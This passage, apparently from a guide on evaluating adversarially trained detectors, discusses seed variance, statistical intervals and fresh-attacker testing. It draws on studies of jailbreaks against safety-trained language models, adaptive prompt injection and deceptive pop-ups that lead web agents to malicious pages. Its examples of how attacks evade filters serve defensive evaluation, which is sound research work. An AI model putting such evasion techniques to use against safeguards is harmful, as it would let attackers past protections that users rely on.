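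Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They tried to certify the same 100 test images for each network, with up to five minutes per image. Ordinary accuracy averaged 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At $\epsilon = 0.007$, the share of images certified averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks.

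The contrast between 0.057 and 28.9 comes partly from the study's design. Le and Cao stopped each run once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which kept the accuracies close together. They also measured robustness where it changes fastest. The average certified share fell from 81.6% at $\epsilon = 0.006$ to 22.3% at $\epsilon = 0.008$, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A spread of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001 in the size of change that the networks tolerate, which is still a real difference but sounds much less extreme, at about a seventh of the limit.

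A more serious objection is that Le and Cao did not train these networks to be robust. They used ordinary training on unattacked digits, which rewards correct answers but largely leaves to chance whether those answers stay the same under small changes to the input. Certification also gives only a lower bound on robustness. Croce and colleagues note that such bounds are often well below the true robustness, especially when certification played no part in training. Some of the ten networks may therefore be harder to verify without being much easier to attack. Attacking all ten would help show whether they differ in robustness or mainly in how easy they are to verify, but Le and Cao report only the certification results.

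They compare their figures with 11 papers on certified robustness, whose largest reported improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, without confidence intervals. All of these gains are smaller than the 28.9-point spread. However, those papers developed methods for making networks certifiably robust, so the spread from networks trained without such methods is a poor estimate of theirs. The complaint about missing intervals is still fair, because readers can't tell how much those papers' results vary between training runs.

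The experiment suggests that runs can agree closely on the quantity that training optimises but differ a lot on one that it ignores. In the running example, the detector is trained for accuracy against the co-trained attacker, so five runs could all reach about 96% on that measure and still differ widely against attackers not used in training.

### Real differences or test-set noise

Models from different runs may be equally good even when their scores differ. Le and Cao summarise a disagreement about whether this is true for ordinary accuracy. Picard (2021) trained image classifiers on the large ImageNet dataset with 50 seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.1 points and a gap of 0.5 points between the best and worst. He considered this troubling because many researchers would treat a 0.5-point gain as a significant advance. Jordan (2023) found that seeds that did better on one test set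 did no better on average on another, with a correlation of only 3.1%. He argues that the models differ very little in accuracy over the whole population of images, and that most of the measured variation comes from the limited test set.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose every run gets 90% of all possible images right, but each run makes its mistakes on different borderline images. A test set contains a limited number of borderline images, so some runs will happen to get more of them right. Picard's warning applies to anyone who claims a 0.5-point improvement from one run. Jordan's result implies that picking the seed with the best test score gains almost nothing on new images.

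Le and Cao borrowed Jordan's test for certified robustness. They split their 100 images into two halves, counted how many each network had certified in each half, and calculated the correlation across the ten networks. If the true scores have variance $\sigma^2$ between runs, the correlation should be about

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + v/(n/2)}, \qquad v \le p(1-p),$$

where $n$ is the number of images, $p$ is the average score and $v$ is the noise per image. With no real difference between runs, $\sigma^2$ is zero and so is the correlation.

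For the digit networks, the correlation was between 96.6% and 98.9%. At $\epsilon = 0.007$, noise from using 100 images could produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points. The observed standard deviation was 28.9 points, so these networks really differ.

On a second dataset, photographs of Mars that may or may not show frost, the correlation fell as low as 0.311. Le and Cao conclude that a lucky seed can't be relied on to stay lucky on new data. But the spread between runs was also much smaller on this dataset. At $\epsilon = 0.0006$, where the correlation was weakest, the standard deviation was 5.9 points, of which noise could explain up to 4.9. With these figures, the formula gives an expected correlation of at least 0.19, against an observed 0.31. At $\epsilon = 0.0009$ the standard deviation was 11.8 points, and the formula gives at least 0.71, against an observed 0.73. The results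 therefore fit the simpler explanation that large differences between runs carry over to new images, while small ones are hard to detect with 100 images. A correlation based on ten networks is also very imprecise. The 95% interval around 0.31 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

Jordan's argument could explain the variation among the five CIFAR-10 runs under attack, but it clearly fails for the certified digit networks. The CIFAR-10 runs' robust accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.18 points on a test set of 10,000 images. Chance alone would produce that spread if each run's result under attack were an independent coin flip on about 13% of the images and never varied on the rest.

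Jordan's reassurance is also hard to apply to adaptive attackers, because it concerns average accuracy on inputs drawn at random, whereas an adaptive attacker searches for a particular detector's mistakes. Two detectors could have the same average accuracy, each missing 1% of all possible attacks, but the first would be less secure if its misses were close to well-known attacks and the second's were much harder to find.

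### Repeated safety training of language models

Chang and colleagues studied how often jailbreaks succeed and which ones succeed. They started from language models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset. They then gave each model the same safety training with two seeds, which changed only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models of a billion parameters each. For each model, they collected 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded the share that were not refusals.

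Chang and colleagues split the variance in the models' average compliance rate into three sources. The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of it, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, although the 95% intervals are wide (16% to 59% for the pretraining run, for example). Among models pretrained on the same dataset, the safety-training seed therefore accounts for $19/(32+19)$, or 37%, of the variance. A team that repeated only the safety training would see about 61% of the standard deviation it would see if it repeated the pretraining too, since $\sqrt{0.37}\approx 0.61$.

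When a detector is built on a pretrained language model, five repetitions of the 40-round loop from the same starting model would show how much the loop's results vary, but not how much they would change with another pretraining run. If everyone who uses the method downloads the same starting model, the loop's variation alone may be the right thing to measure.

The pretraining run had a much larger effect than the safety-training seed on which jailbreaks worked. Success rates across prompts correlated at 0.984 between models that differed only in the safety-training seed. The correlation was 0.811 between models from different pretraining runs on the same data, and only slightly lower, at 0.779, when the data also differed. Among 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective against both models in 67% of pairs with different safety-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs with different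 pretraining seeds. Two runs can have similar overall success rates but different weak points. All the prompts were fixed in advance, so the study doesn't measure how much the models would differ against an attacker who adapted to each.

In more ordinary fine-tuning, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for three ways of safety-training Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. Over all matching checkpoints, the largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points for the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests and 8 points for the rate of refusals of harmless requests on XSTest, a standard test of overcaution. Unsafe answers correspond to a detector's misses and these refusals to its false alarms, so a stable miss rate doesn't guarantee a stable false-alarm rate. With only two seeds, these figures are rough. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation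 could be anywhere from about half to 32 times the estimate from a single pair.

### Ten runs of Territory Paint Wars

Singh's study is more useful for working out what a set of runs can support, because it lists all ten results against the random player: 93.9, 56.8, 84.8, 90.8, 55.7, 75.8, 80.6, 74.7, 79.2 and 78.5%. Their mean is $\bar x = 77.1$ and their standard deviation is $s = 12.6$. A 95% confidence interval for the method's average result is

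$$\bar x \pm t_{n-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt n} = 77.1 \pm 2.26\times\frac{12.6}{\sqrt{10}},$$

or about 68% to 86%. Here $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution, which replaces the usual 1.96 with a larger number when there are few runs.

Someone who plans to train one new agent needs a prediction interval instead. It has to cover the uncertainty in the average and also the spread of individual runs around it:

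$$\bar x \pm t_{n-1}\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1n} = 77.1 \pm 29.9.$$

The prediction interval runs from about 47% to 107%, or in practice to the 100% ceiling. More runs would narrow the confidence interval towards a single point, but the prediction interval would never get much narrower than 1.96 standard deviations on either side. When a paper reports "77.1 ± 9.0" from ten runs, that range is for the average. Four of Singh's ten runs lie outside it, so a reader who expects the next run to land there will often be wrong.

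Both intervals rely on the scores being roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful because they can't exceed 100% and two of them are far below the rest. A cruder prediction doesn't need this assumption. If the runs are independent, a new run is equally likely to take any rank among the eleven, so it has a one in eleven (9%) chance of being worse than every run so far.

Some of the spread comes from the test games. Singh tested eight agents on 100 games each and two on 500. An agent with a true win rate of 77% has a standard error of 4.2 points over 100 games and 1.9 points over 500. Averaged over the ten agents, this sampling noise has a variance of about 13.6, compared with a total variance of 158. Subtracting it gives

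$$\sqrt{158.4-13.6}\approx 12.0,$$

so even with unlimited test games the standard deviation would only fall from 12.6 to about 12 points.

According to Singh, the two weakest agents did worse because they learned more slowly and were still improving when training ended. If so, longer training might shrink the spread, but anyone who used the same training length would still have a real chance of getting a weak agent. Training scores would not have identified these two agents. They won 55.4% and 56.1% of their training games, while three others with training scores between 55.5% and 56.3% beat the random player 75% to 81% of the time.

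The spread also makes single-run comparisons hard to interpret. When Singh removed the reward for winning a game and trained one agent, it won 87.1% against the random player, ten points above the ten-run average but 6.8 points below the full version's result with the same seed. Reusing the seed doesn't make the comparison much fairer, because the two runs diverge once their rewards differ. If both versions have a standard deviation of 12.6 points, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 18, so neither gap is strong evidence about whether the reward helps. The study would have needed about 25 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten points.

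Larger effects are detectable despite the variation between runs. Singh tested the ten-run average against the 21.6% from the single collapsed run and got a t-statistic of 13.9, but this treats the 21.6% as exact. If runs of that earlier version vary as much as the ten later runs did, the statistic falls to about 4.2, which is still strong evidence of a difference.

### How many runs are enough

The running example has only one training run, so a reader can't estimate the spread from it and has to use a figure from elsewhere. If the true standard deviation were 0.2 points, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, a second run would probably land within about 0.6 points of 96%. If it were 12 points, as in Territory Paint Wars, the second run could easily fall below 70%.

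The uncertainty falls quickly over the first few extra runs. The table gives 95% intervals in multiples of the observed standard deviation $s$, assuming normally distributed results:

| Runs | Average of the method | One new run | True standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.48 $s$ | ± 4.97 $s$ | 0.52 $s$ to 6.3 $s$ |
| 5 | ± 1.24 $s$ | ± 3.04 $s$ | 0.60 $s$ to 2.9 $s$ |
| 10 | ± 0.72 $s$ | ± 2.37 $s$ | 0.69 $s$ to 1.8 $s$ |

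If repeated runs of the detector had an observed standard deviation of 2 points, three runs would give the average to within 5 points, five runs to within 2.5, and ten to within 1.4. Three runs are enough to show that results vary widely, but three similar scores are only weak evidence of stability because they can occur by chance.

These intervals work poorly if most runs succeed and a few fail badly. Suppose one training run in five produces a detector that misses most attacks. The chance that five runs all succeed is $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$, so about a third of the teams that ran the method five times would see no failures and report a tiny standard deviation. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the failure rate is unknown, then at 95% confidence a single success rules out only rates above 95%, five successes out of five rule out only rates above 45%,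 and ten out of ten rule out only rates above 26%.

Averages can hide such failures. If four detectors score 96% and one scores 60%, the mean is 88.8%, which describes none of them. With so few runs, a paper can list every result, including those from runs the team abandoned or restarted. If researchers rerun failures without reporting them and publish the first run that works, readers will see only successes, however unreliable the method is.

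### When one run is enough

Training a large detector and its attacker together can take weeks, so a team may be able to afford only one run. One run is enough if the claim concerns a single detector, such as a frozen checkpoint that a company plans to deploy. The company's security doesn't depend on whether another seed would have produced a worse detector, and the money for further training runs could instead pay for more attacks on the checkpoint.

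The same reasoning applies to choosing the best of several runs. Le and Cao consider whether researchers could select the network with the highest certified robustness, since a proof applies to a particular network. They reject this as tuning on the test results, and argue that large gains from changing the seed give little confidence that a network has learned the structure of the problem. This is a good objection to presenting the best seed as typical of a method, but it is less convincing against deploying that network, because the proofs stay valid however it was chosen. Selection does inflate the estimate of robustness on new inputs, but testing the chosen network on new data corrects for that.

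A single training run is not enough evidence if the detector will be retrained. Many security systems need regular retraining as attacks change, and each retraining is a new draw from the distribution of runs. If one run in five fails and a company retrains monthly, the chance of a year without a failed detector is $0.8^{12}$, or about 7%. The company could test each new checkpoint before release and keep the old one if the new one fails, which doesn't require estimating the method's failure rate. Other teams that use the paper to train their own detectors but can't run such tests are in a weaker position, because they have to rely on the method.

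## Fixed, co-trained and fresh attackers as tests

A company that tests each retrained detector before release has to choose which attacker to use. The researchers in the running example used the last-round attacker, which took no extra work because the training run had already produced it. Other attackers take more work, but they can expose weaknesses that this one can't.

### What each attacker can reveal

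| Attacker | What a high miss rate reveals | Why a low miss rate may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | The detector fails on known attacks | Nobody designed the attacks for this detector |
| Co-trained attacker | The detector hasn't caught up with its own training partner | The detector trained on this attacker's output, and the attacker may have stalled |
| Attacker from another run | The detector relies on the habits of its own training partner | The attacker learned to get past a different detector |
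| Fresh attacker, trained on the frozen detector | The detector has a weakness that an attacker can learn to use | The attacker may have had a poor start or too small a budget |
| Skilled people | The detector has weaknesses that the automated methods don't look for | People are slow and expensive, and their skill varies |

A fixed set of attacks is repeatable, so the company can run the same 500 on every new version and see at once whether a retrained detector now misses attacks it used to catch. Human attackers are useful because they aren't limited to the moves a programmer gave the automated attacker. If the automated attacker can only reword a single message, a person might think of splitting the instruction across three.

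The table is not a strict ranking. A fixed set of attacks that experts wrote carefully may expose more failures than a fresh attacker that trained for an hour, and an attacker from another run may use an attack that no fresh attacker finds. Researchers can run several of these tests and judge robustness by the worst result.

### Why a successful attack counts for more

Let $m(D,A)$ be the miss rate of detector $D$ on attacks from attacker $A$, with the threshold held fixed. A test covers some set $\mathcal S$ of attackers, but the security reading of the claim concerns the whole set $\mathcal T$ that the threat model allows. Because $\mathcal S$ is part of $\mathcal T$,

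$$\max_{A\in\mathcal S} m(D,A)\;\le\;\max_{A\in\mathcal T} m(D,A).$$

As with exploitability, the highest miss rate found is only a lower bound on the worst case, apart from sampling error. If one attacker in the running example gets 40% of its attacks past the detector, the worst-case miss rate is at least about 40%, no matter how many other attackers failed. With false alarms still at 2%, the worst-case accuracy is at most about 79%.

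If 200 of 500 independent attacks get through, the measured miss rate is 40%, but because of sampling error we can only say with 95% confidence that the true rate for that attacker is above 36%. Picking the highest of many measured rates also inflates the estimate, just as picking the best checkpoint does, so the researchers should run the attacker that produced it again on new cases.

The attack must also stay within the threat model, and its text must still contain the harmful instruction, or a judge's mistake could be counted as a weakness in the detector.

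Failed attacks are harder to interpret. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that the detector has a serious weakness, and that an attacker would find this weakness, if it exists, with probability $q$. After a failed attack, the chance that the weakness exists is

$$\Pr(\text{weak}\mid\text{failure})=\frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

If an attacker with $q=0.9$ fails, the chance falls from 50% to 9%. With $q=0.1$, it falls only to 47%, so we learn little from the test. If five attackers with $q=0.5$ all fail and their failures are independent, the chance falls to 3%. But attackers that share a starting model and a search method tend to miss the same things, so their failures are usually not independent.

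The value of $q$ is low when the attack has a bug. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that covers 102 attacks on nine image classifiers. Each attack's optimality score measures how close it comes to the best result any of the attacks achieved at each size of image change. APGD, a standard attack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. Anyone who used the weaker version would have thought the classifiers much more robust than they were.

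### Adversaries retrained from scratch

Researchers noticed early on that a co-trained attacker can fail where a fresh one succeeds. In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Abadi and Andersen (2016) trained three neural networks together. Alice encrypted a 16-bit message with a secret key, Bob decrypted it with the same key, and Eve tried to reconstruct it without the key. Alice and Bob were trained to communicate accurately while keeping Eve at the level of random guessing, which gets 8 of the 16 bits wrong on average. Eve was trained on two batches for every one of theirs to give her a slight advantage.

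In 14 of 20 runs, Bob reconstructed the message almost perfectly and Eve got at least 7.3 bits wrong. Abadi and Andersen then froze Alice and Bob and retrained Eve from scratch five times, for up to 250,000 steps each. The error of the retrained Eves ranged from 4.67 to 6.97 bits across the 14 runs, with a mean of 6.1. None of the runs would have met the original standard of 7.3 bits. Abadi and Andersen used a lower standard of 6 bits, which they call somewhat arbitrary, and counted 10 of the 20 runs as successes.

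The results were worse for public-key encryption, where everyone can see the key that encrypts a message. The networks often appeared to communicate secretly, but a retrained Eve could then read the messages nearly as well as Bob. In one run the system withstood five retrained Eves, but Eve learned to read the messages after Alice and Bob trained further.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found the same problem in work on fairness. They trained an encoder, a network that turns a tweet into a list of numbers, so that a classifier could predict the tweet's sentiment from those numbers but an adversary could not predict the author's race. The encoder is the defender here, and the adversary is a co-trained attacker. An automatic method assigned the race labels based on location and wording. Random guessing would identify the race label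 correctly 50% of the time.

After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, so the encoder seemed to have removed the information. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the adversary's architecture on the same data. Its accuracy was 56.0%, and 59.7% in a further experiment with tweets not used in the adversarial training. A classifier trained on an encoder that had never faced an adversary reached 64.5%. Adversarial training had therefore removed only some of the information.

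The new classifier had no advantage in size or data. It may have succeeded because the co-trained adversary had to adapt to an encoder that changed after every update, while the new classifier trained against a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg also found that new classifiers could recover the information even from the encoder's own training tweets. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the leak to 54.8%, but no method they tried removed it completely.

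### Defended Go programs

Go is useful for studying fresh attackers because no judge is needed to decide who won. KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human, has a known weakness. An opponent can lead it into building a ring-shaped group of stones whose safety it misjudges, and then capture the whole group. Human players can easily learn to avoid this. KataGo's developer added such positions to its training data, and the resulting version never lost to the original attacking program.

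That was a test against a fixed attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) trained the attacker further against the defended version, which raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%. The extra training used 8% as much computation as the defence, and the new attack was a slight variant of the old one.

Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo trained partly against the latest attacker, which then trained against a frozen copy of the improved program. With a moderate amount of search, the final program lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. It did much worse against attackers that had trained on the finished version:

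- The ninth attacker, which continued from the eighth, won 42% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Its training took 26% of the computation spent on the program.
- A separate attacker, which started from an early checkpoint and never met the intermediate versions, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. It used less than 5% of the program's computation, but it won only 4% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

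The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly against the programs they trained on. Anyone who stopped after one of those rounds could have concluded that the defence was working. But the ninth attacker later beat all the earlier programs too, so Tseng and colleagues think these programs were no more robust than the final one and that their attackers had got stuck during training.

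Online players also found new arrangements of the ring, which the developer added to the training data. A human expert reproduced several of the learned attacks by hand, so a person may be able to repeat an attack even if discovering it takes hundreds of days of computing.

The percentages from the Go experiments don't carry over to detectors, because they are win rates rather than miss rates and an attacker in Go has a whole game in which to set a trap. But the experiments show that training against nine successive attackers can leave a system open to a tenth attacker that uses a variation on the same idea.

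### How to run a fresh-attacker test

For the running example, the test would go as follows.

1. **Freeze the detector.** The researchers fix its weights and its threshold, along with any filters around it. If they adjusted the threshold after seeing the attacks, they would be testing a different detector.
2. **Set the rules and the budget.** They write down what the attacker can see and send, what counts as success, and how much it may spend. The budget should include queries, training steps, restarts and any tuning of the attacker's settings.
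3. **Vary the starts and seeds.** Some attackers start from the last co-trained attacker, which already knows useful tricks but may be stuck in them. Others start from an early checkpoint or an untrained model. Each start gets several seeds.
4. **Check the attacker on a weak detector.** The same attack program should easily beat a detector that trained only on a fixed attack set. If it can't, the researchers have to repair the attacker before its failures against the real detector mean anything.
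5. **Train and record.** Each attacker trains against the frozen detector, and the researchers measure the miss rate at regular points on a set of validation cases. They keep the best checkpoint of each attacker, since a real attacker would use its best version and not necessarily its last.
6. **Score on new cases.** The chosen checkpoints attack goals that played no part in training or selection, and people check a sample of the successes. The researchers report the result for every attacker as well as the highest.

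The check in step 4 catches only serious faults. An attacker that beats a very weak detector may still fail to find a subtle weakness in a good one, so it helps to use several detectors of increasing strength.

The measurements from step 5 give a budget curve, with the attacker's budget on the horizontal axis and the miss rate on the vertical. Suppose two detectors produce these invented results:

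| Queries per attack | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 31% |
| 100,000 | 17% | 58% |

Detector Y is the better choice if the service closes accounts after 100 queries, but the worse one if attackers can make 10,000. A single measurement at 1,000 queries would have made the two detectors look about equal. The curve for X has nearly levelled off, which is encouraging, but the attacker may have stalled, as can happen with a training curve. Restarting the attack from another point or switching to another method would help show whether it has. The curve for Y is still climbing at the largest budget, so 58% is not its worst case.

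The Go experiments show why the whole curve is useful. The separate attacker won over 60% of games against the final program at 256 positions per move after about 500 days of computing on one graphics processor. This was faster than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended program, so the defence looks useless at that setting. But the defended program was much harder to beat with more search. The attacker had stalled at a 4% win rate against 4,096 positions per move after about 1,400 days, whereas the original attack had quickly extended to high search settings against the undefended program. The defence therefore made this kind of attack require more computing at high search settings, but did not remove the weakness.

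### Why budgets must match

The highest miss rate can only go up as researchers add attackers. Suppose fresh attackers produce miss rates that average 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of three attackers will average about 24%, and the best of 15 about 29%. If one team tests its detector with three attackers and another tests an equally good detector with 15, the first detector will look about five points better because it faced fewer attackers.

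The problem is worse when attackers rarely succeed. If each attacker has a 20% chance of finding a serious weakness, at least one of three attackers will find it 49% of the time, and at least one of 15 will find it 96% of the time. Two identical detectors could therefore have reported worst cases of 6% and 60% if only one detector's attackers found the weakness.

Counting attackers isn't enough, because one attacker may restart internally or try many settings before it returns a result. AttackBench therefore counts every forward and backward pass through the network and stops each attack at the same total. It also keeps each attack's best result within that budget, whereas many libraries return the last one.

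Comparing detectors requires attacking each one with the same budget. A company that only wants to know whether its own detector is safe has no reason to stop at someone else's budget, and should attack for as long as its resources allow.

### The IO-AI re-attack

Tian and Rizoiu ran a fresh-attacker test on four detectors of state-sponsored influence operations. Their system, IO-AI, simulates accounts that take part in such operations. For each post, a simulated account chooses an emotion, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait, from ten seconds to a day. A frozen language model then writes the text. After each post, the detector reads the account's history so far and either waits, flags the account or passes it as genuine. It gains 1 for a correct decision and loses 1 for a false alarm, 2 for a miss and a small amount for waiting.

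The agents have three possible starting points. A cloned agent copies the posting behaviour of real campaigns from Twitter's archive. An engagement agent is a clone trained further to draw more reactions, and an evasion agent is a clone trained further to get past a separate, fixed detector. Each of these plays three games against a new detector, with the goal of evading it, drawing reactions, or both. In these nine games, agent and detector train in turn, sometimes against stored material from earlier rounds. In a tenth game, the cloned agent stays fixed and only the detector learns.

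Tian and Rizoiu then tested each of the ten resulting agents against all ten detectors and ranked the agents by how often the detectors missed them on average. Finally, they trained a new detector on the ten agents, starting with the easiest and adding harder ones as it improved. At every stage, it trained most often on the agents it missed most.

They compared the full method with three alternatives: a detector trained only on 12 archived campaigns, one co-trained with evasion agents, and one trained on the whole population of agents in random order. In the main results, the full method missed 15% of adaptive agents and the archive detector missed 43%, with similar false-alarm rates of 10% and 12%.

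However, the "adaptive" columns in their comparison of detection scores use new posting histories from the frozen agents that the full detector had trained on, and the 15% appears to come from the same agents. These agents had adapted to other detectors in the earlier games, but not to the one under test. The comparison is also uneven because the archive detector had not trained on any of them.

To address this, Tian and Rizoiu ran a re-attack in which they froze the four detectors and trained fresh agents to evade each one, from all three starting points, with five new seeds and 100 training iterations. The table gives the old agent's miss rate, then the average for the fresh agents.

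| Frozen detector | Cloned start | Engagement start | Evasion start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 41% → 78% | 28% → 52% | 46% → 81% |
| Co-trained with evasion agents | 33% → 64% | 24% → 41% | 19% → 31% |
| Population, random order | 22% → 37% | 17% → 26% | 21% → 34% |
| Full method | 15% → 23% | 12% → 18% | 16% → 22% |

The second row is closest to the running example. That detector missed 19% of the old evasion agents, the kind it had trained with. Its miss rate rose to 33% against the old cloned agent and to 64% against fresh agents from the cloned start. A paper that reported only the 19% would have understated the worst result by 45 percentage points.

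The full method did best from every start. Its worst average was 23% of agents getting past the detector, compared with 37% for random order, 64% for the co-trained detector and 81% for the archive detector. The archive detector also serves as the weak detector that a fresh-attacker test needs. The same attack program got 52% to 81% of its agents past it, so the full method's low figures are not simply due to a broken attacker.

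There are still several reasons to treat 23% as a lower bound:

- It is an average over five seeds. If the reported spread of 4 points is the standard deviation between those seeds, the best single attacker probably reached about 28%, and can't have gone much above 30%.
- The fresh agents choose from the same emotions, post types and waiting times as the old ones, use the same text generator and begin from the same three starting points. An operator who coordinated several accounts, for example, would have options that no agent in the experiment had.
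- Agents from the cloned start paid a penalty for straying from the behaviour of real campaigns. Without this penalty, such agents evaded detection 5 to 8 points more often in the original games. They also behaved much less like the archived accounts, so whether the penalty makes the test more realistic or just easier depends on what a real operator would be willing to change.
- The final iteration may not have been the agents' best. Against the random-order detector, agents from the cloned start passed a 50% miss rate on validation data after about 72 iterations, but the reported final figure on the evaluation data is 37%. The two datasets differ, which could explain the gap, but the miss rate may also have fallen by the end.

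A budget curve for each detector would help with this last point and show whether the full method's miss rate was still rising at iteration 100. The seeds vary the attacker, so the test gives little information about how much the result would change if Tian and Rizoiu retrained the detector. The next section covers the detector's performance on real campaigns from unseen actors and later periods.

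### Measuring the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks

Some studies measure how much worse defences do when the attacker adapts. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven existing defences against prompt injection. For each defence, they took the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the average attack success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

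The fixed and adaptive success rates are not directly comparable. He and colleagues measured the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, because of the cost, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they describe as a vulnerable subset. If those 40 cases were easier to attack, the success rate would have risen even without adaptation. Suppose fixed attacks succeed on 21.7% of all cases but on 35% of the vulnerable ones. Adaptation would then account for only about 7 points of the 20-point increase. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of case selection. With 40 cases, a success rate near 50% also has a standard error of about 8 points for any one defence.

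The direction of the result is still believable. Fixed attacks had low success rates against several defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. He and colleagues give examples of how this happens. In one, a filter had learned to recognise commands, so the attacker rewrote the instruction as a noun phrase in a remark about a morning meeting. The attack had the same goal but no longer looked like the attacks in the filter's training data.

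They also argue that an adaptive attacker can be too narrow to train a good defence, because it keeps repeating whatever works. Their method therefore rewards the training attacker for using strategies that earlier attacks don't cover. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time against the resulting defence, and the average success rate was 2.9% on one model and 3.8% on the other. These low rates don't show that a stronger attack would also fail, and they come from the team that designed the defence.

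### Are strong attackers realistic?

Developers sometimes object that such tests are unfair because outsiders can't read the weights of a detector that runs on a company's servers, and few would spend 500 days of computing to get past a spam filter. The objection is correct about what the claim covers. If a paper claims robustness only against attackers who see the detector's labels and have 1,000 queries, a successful attack that uses full access to the weights doesn't refute it.

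Weaker attackers can succeed too. He and colleagues' adaptive attacks were all black-box, and the Go attackers could query the program's network but not inspect its weights. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has no access to weights or gradients and gets at most ten rounds of queries. The targets are AI agents that browse the web for a user. The attacker shows them a harmless-looking pop-up, such as a request to sign in again, whose button leads to a malicious page or file. The attack succeeds only if the agent completes the harmful step, for instance by typing into the false sign-in page, before the defence raises an alarm. The average success rate was 91.9% across 10 defence set-ups for agents that only see screenshots, and 92.0% across 11 set-ups for agents that also read the page's code.

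The attacker in this study is weak in some respects, but it knows how each defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, and it receives the defence's explanations as feedback, which a real attacker might never see. The malicious address is also invisible in the screenshot, so some defences lacked information they needed, and the 92% does not measure adaptation alone. However, Zhang and colleagues found that pages which worked against one agent also worked against others without any new queries. An attacker can therefore practise on their own system, where no one counts queries or closes accounts, so a query limit on the real target offers less protection than it seems to.

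There is also a practical reason to give the test attacker more access than a real one would have. A research team might have two weeks to look for weaknesses, while a deployed detector may face thousands of people over several years. Access to the weights can partly make up for the team's lack of time. But attacks that use the weights can be unreliable on text, and a failed white-box attack does not prove that black-box attackers would fail too. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues also argue for testing defences against strong attackers that adapt to each defence.

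No finite test can represent an unlimited attacker, so a claim of robustness against one needs a proof. For limited attackers, researchers can report a separate success rate for each level of access and budget. In the running example, the co-trained attacker might succeed in 6% of its attacks, the best of 15 fresh attackers that saw only labels and had 10,000 queries in 31%, and the best of 15 that could read the weights in 55%. A company that keeps its detector on its own servers would look mainly at the 31%, and one that publishes its weights would have to plan for at least 55%.

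## Testing on kinds of attack the detector never trained on

A fresh attacker can only try the moves that its programmers allowed. If every attacker in the running example writes a single message in plain English, none of them will write in Zulu or spell the instruction out in code numbers, however many queries they get. The simulated accounts in the IO-AI re-attack had a similar limit, since they chose only the emotion, type and timing of their posts. To find out how a detector handles other kinds of attack, researchers have to get those attacks from another source.

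An attack family is a group of attacks that share a method, source or goal. Let $c_f$ be the share of attacks from family $f$ that the detector catches, and $w_f$ the family's share of the test attacks. The overall detection rate is then

$$\sum_f w_f\,c_f.$$

Testing on another 500 attacks from the last-round attacker would show whether the detector had memorised particular texts, because a detector that had would do worse on new ones. But a family that this attacker never uses has $w_f = 0$, so the score would be the same whether the detector caught all of that family or none of it.

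Suppose an attacker often begins attacks with "For training purposes". A detector that has learned to flag this opening will catch new attacks from the same attacker but miss a translated attack with the same goal. A detector that has learned to recognise instructions that conflict with the user's request might catch both. We can distinguish the two detectors only by testing them on a kind of attack that neither trained on.

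### Ways to hold attacks out

| What researchers hold out | Example | Weakness it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Train on role-play, test on encoded text | Reliance on one trick |
| Generating model | Train on attacks written by one language model, test on another's | Reliance on one model's style |
| Dataset | Keep one published collection out of training | Reliance on formatting and other marks of the source |
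| Goal | Train on attempts to steal passwords, test on attempts to send money | Reliance on subject matter |
| Actor | Train on one government's campaigns, test on another's | Reliance on one group's habits |
| Time | Train on data up to June, test on data from July | Failure to keep up as attacks and ordinary use change |

A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others. A detector may recognise role-play from any language model and still miss encoded text.

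The usual way to hold out methods is leave-one-family-out testing. With four families, it works like this:

1. Sort the attacks into families by the method that produced them, and merge any that share templates.
2. Remove one family from everything that shapes the detector, including tuning and the choice of threshold and checkpoint.
3. Train a new detector on the other three families and the benign training cases.
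4. Test it once on the removed family, and on benign cases from a source it hasn't seen.
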